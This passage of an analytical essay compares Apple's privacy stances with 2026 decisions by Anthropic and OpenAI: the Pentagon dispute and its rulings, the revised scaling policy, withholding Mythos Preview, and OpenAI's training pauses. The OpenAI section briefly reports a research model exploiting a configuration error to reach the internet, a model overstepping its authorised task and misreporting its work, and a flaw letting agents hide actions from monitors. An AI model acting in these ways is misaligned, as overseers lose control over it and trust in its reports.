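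Apple was firm when the cost fell on its rivals, as with tracking, or when refusal protected its reputation. It was flexible when a government could close a large market to it or when a lot of its own revenue was at stake. Britain falls between these cases, since Apple could remove one feature there and keep selling phones. The photo scanning plan fits this pattern less well, because the pressure came from the people who cared most about privacy.

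Five episodes picked with hindsight would fit several theories, and a company that sincerely cared about privacy might have made most of the same choices. But the pattern suggests where another company's promise might be weak. Anthropic's pledge against advertisements is a poor test because keeping it costs so little now. Refusing a government or stopping work on new models would be a much better test.

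### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon used on classified systems. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article that cites Al Jazeera and Reuters.

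Anthropic's terms ruled out two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that the company allow any lawful use. He threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under a Cold War law, and to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Dario Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. He refused the demand on 26 February. He argued that current models weren't reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that AI could combine scattered but legally available data into a detailed picture of anybody's life.

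The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors that supply much of Anthropic's computing power and sell Claude to their own customers, so a ban that broad could have crippled the company.

The formal decision of 3 March was narrower. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that it barred Anthropic's products from contracts with the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. (FASCSA is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, one of the two laws that Hegseth used.)

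### What refusing cost

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic earned $35 billion in the year to September 2026, so those contracts were worth less than $350 million. Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but it has good reason to describe the damage as large because it is asking a court to intervene.

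The indirect cost is harder to estimate. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A customer that sells to the military and uses Claude to write its software would have reason to do so. Yet the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year on Claude rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express. It might have risen further without the dispute, but any loss was small compared with the growth.

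Consumers reacted in Anthropic's favour, at least for a few days. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that daily US uninstalls of ChatGPT almost quadrupled. This is better evidence of consumer interest in a lab's principles than the jump after the Super Bowl commercials, because Anthropic hadn't bought the attention. But daily app figures move a lot during a big news story, and ChatGPT still passed a billion weekly users by August.

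### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had used two laws. In August, the California judge found that the government had acted illegally and punished Anthropic for its views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge struck down the designation made under a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems.

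The appeals court in Washington ruled for the government, two to one, on 25 September. The law, FASCSA, covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that this didn't require hostile intent, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice.

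The evidence in the Washington case matters for anybody selling safety. Steptoe reports the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The department feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate mid-mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

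A hospital and an army both want a model that does as it is told, so a limit that protects other people can look to the buyer like a defect. Anthropic's two restrictions mainly protect people whom the army might watch or attack, and those people aren't parties to the contract. This is the clearest example of the problem with the fourth premise.

*D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, a lawyers' alert in National Law Review, says that military contractors should still treat the ban as being in force. It also warns that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive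 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

Apple's record in China suggested that Anthropic would give way when a government threatened to cut off much of its business, but Anthropic refused. The comparison is too harsh on Apple, though, because Anthropic could sue its government and expect a fair hearing, as Apple could in the US in 2016 but not in China. Refusing also cost Anthropic little direct revenue and won it admiration. But nobody could have known in February how narrow the ban would turn out to be, so Anthropic's refusal is stronger evidence of firmness than Apple's fight with the FBI.

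### The end of the pledge to pause

Two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon, a new version of Anthropic's safety rules took effect. The original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training, or delay releasing a model, whenever its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities. The main rule applied regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced this with a promise to delay development if the company believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If a careless rival was close behind, Anthropic could continue.

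Anthropic gave three main reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had become less interested in regulation. And some of the safeguards needed for stronger models, such as security good enough to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, were beyond any single company. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping model training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone.

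The invented numbers from the discussion of the race illustrate his argument. There, a careful lab with a 30% chance of being first to build extremely powerful AI lowered the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 17%. If that lab pauses alone and never catches up, the risk goes back to 20%, so on these assumptions a lone pause makes the world slightly more dangerous.

But the example leaves out how other people would react to a pause. If a leading lab stopped work and explained that it couldn't make its next model safe, the news would be startling and much harder for governments to ignore than another essay. The old pledge was valuable partly because the company couldn't easily back out of it. Chris Painter of METR, which had promoted such policies from the start, told TIME that the change suggested methods of measuring and controlling risk weren't keeping up with the models. He also worried that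 without a fixed threshold for raising the alarm, danger could grow gradually and never force a decision.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. The company knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that governments might do nothing. For two and a half years it received credit for an unconditional pledge, then withdrew the pledge as its models approached the next set of thresholds. This closely fits the pattern in Apple's record. Pausing would have threatened nearly all of Anthropic's revenue, while few customers read safety frameworks, so both p and L in the formula above were small.

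The new policy did add a requirement for regular Risk Reports and rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. METR's May 2026 criticism of Anthropic's evidence came out of this system. Readers can therefore learn more about Anthropic's risks than before, even though the company has promised to do less about them. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether anyone with power acts on the reports. Anthropic also admits that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. David Hsu, a Wharton professor, told CBS that the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that "capability could outpace safety."

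Investors can't be blamed for the change, since it came nine months before the company sold shares to the public. They will have little say over future changes either. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. According to Anthropic's filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake, chooses a majority of the directors, but thezvi notes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. This arrangement protects the promises from shareholders who want faster growth. It also means that keeping the promises depends mainly on the founders, and customers and shareholders have no vote that could stop them from changing their minds. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that shareholders have to trust the founders always to do the right thing for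 humanity.

### Holding back Mythos

Six weeks after dropping the pledge, Anthropic did roughly what the old policy was meant to make it do. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company decided not to put it on general sale. The model had found serious weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, and more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired at the time. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their software first, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and the foundation behind the Linux operating system, and promised up to $100 million of free use.

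No law required this, and the new policy probably didn't either. Anthropic gave up sales of its strongest model while businesses were moving quickly to whichever model was best. The people who benefited included everyone who uses a web browser, most of whom have never paid Anthropic.

Anthropic gave up less by restricting the model's release than it might seem. Announcing that the model was too dangerous to sell was excellent publicity because it implied that the model was very capable. The organisations with early access were among the largest possible customers, and Anthropic was short of computing power, so it might have struggled to serve everybody anyway. A careless release that led to attacks on banks or hospitals would also have ruined its reputation. A purely commercial lab might have made the same choice, though a lab with no safety brand would have had less to lose by releasing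 the model.

In June the Commerce Department imposed a far more abrupt restriction by placing worldwide export controls on two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the controls and the models returned. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Fortune (2026) that such orders could have a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions.

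### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI is a useful comparison because it depends much less on a reputation for caution. If labs keep expensive promises because of their brand, OpenAI should hold back less often than Anthropic.

OpenAI held back repeatedly in the second half of 2026. In August it stopped training its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model (Miranda, 2026, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*). It stopped again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September. Press Trust of India had earlier given 20 September, which fits better with the pause being announced by the 25th.

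OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so if the later date is right the pause lasted at most 11 days. During the pause it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. OpenAI also cut off internet access during training. The pause had some practical results, but not everything was fixed before training resumed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in a review earlier that year, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but neither group had checked the repairs.

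OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026) reports that the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

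The delay was probably expensive. If a new model adds 10% to a lab's revenue, as in the earlier invented example, seven weeks without it would cost about 1.3% of a year's revenue, or between $0.5 billion and $0.9 billion at OpenAI's reported annual rates. But a model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product. A business that gave it access to its files would be the first to suffer, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait, as any lab would have.

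### Whether the brand made the difference

The decisions differ in what came before them.

| Decision in 2026 | Had the lab's AI just broken into or probed outside systems? | Had a government applied pressure? | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | No | No order, but little prospect of rules for rivals | Less restraint |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (February) | No | Yes, to remove limits | Restraint kept |
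| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview (April) | No | No public order | More restraint |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | Yes, at Hugging Face in July | Some, after the break-in | More restraint |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 (September) | Yes | Growing | More restraint |

In this list, OpenAI restrained itself only after an incident. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and limited Mythos before any outside company had reported a loss. That is some evidence that a lab's character matters. The Pentagon case is the clearest comparison because both labs faced the same customer in the same week.

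Even there the difference is smaller than the publicity suggested. OpenAI said that its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it had accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule and relied on existing law, technical controls and its own staff to enforce the limits. Sam Altman later conceded that the deal looked opportunistic and sloppy. After users and employees objected, OpenAI added stronger wording on surveillance, which moved it closer to Anthropic's position, though Anthropic had already suffered for taking that position.

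Incidents also explain part of Anthropic's conduct, since it searched its own records for break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A serious accident seems to have done more to make both companies take routine precautions like this than anything they had told their customers.

A safety brand might make a lab act before an accident. One refused contract and one delayed model are too few to prove that, and the founders' beliefs could explain both instead. The difference matters because a rival could copy Anthropic's brand in a few months, but if its leaders didn't share those beliefs, it would probably behave differently when a refusal became expensive.

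Government pressure has been a poor substitute for either. Between February and June 2026 the American government punished Anthropic for keeping two limits on its product, then forced it to withdraw two models from everyone. The first action made caution more expensive, and the second made it compulsory for a few weeks, on terms no lab could have planned for. If the Washington ruling stands, any company that sells AI to the military has to consider that its own restrictions could get it excluded. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this argument in its petition. The argument is self-interested, but a lab deciding whether to write such limits into its next contract would be foolish to ignore it.
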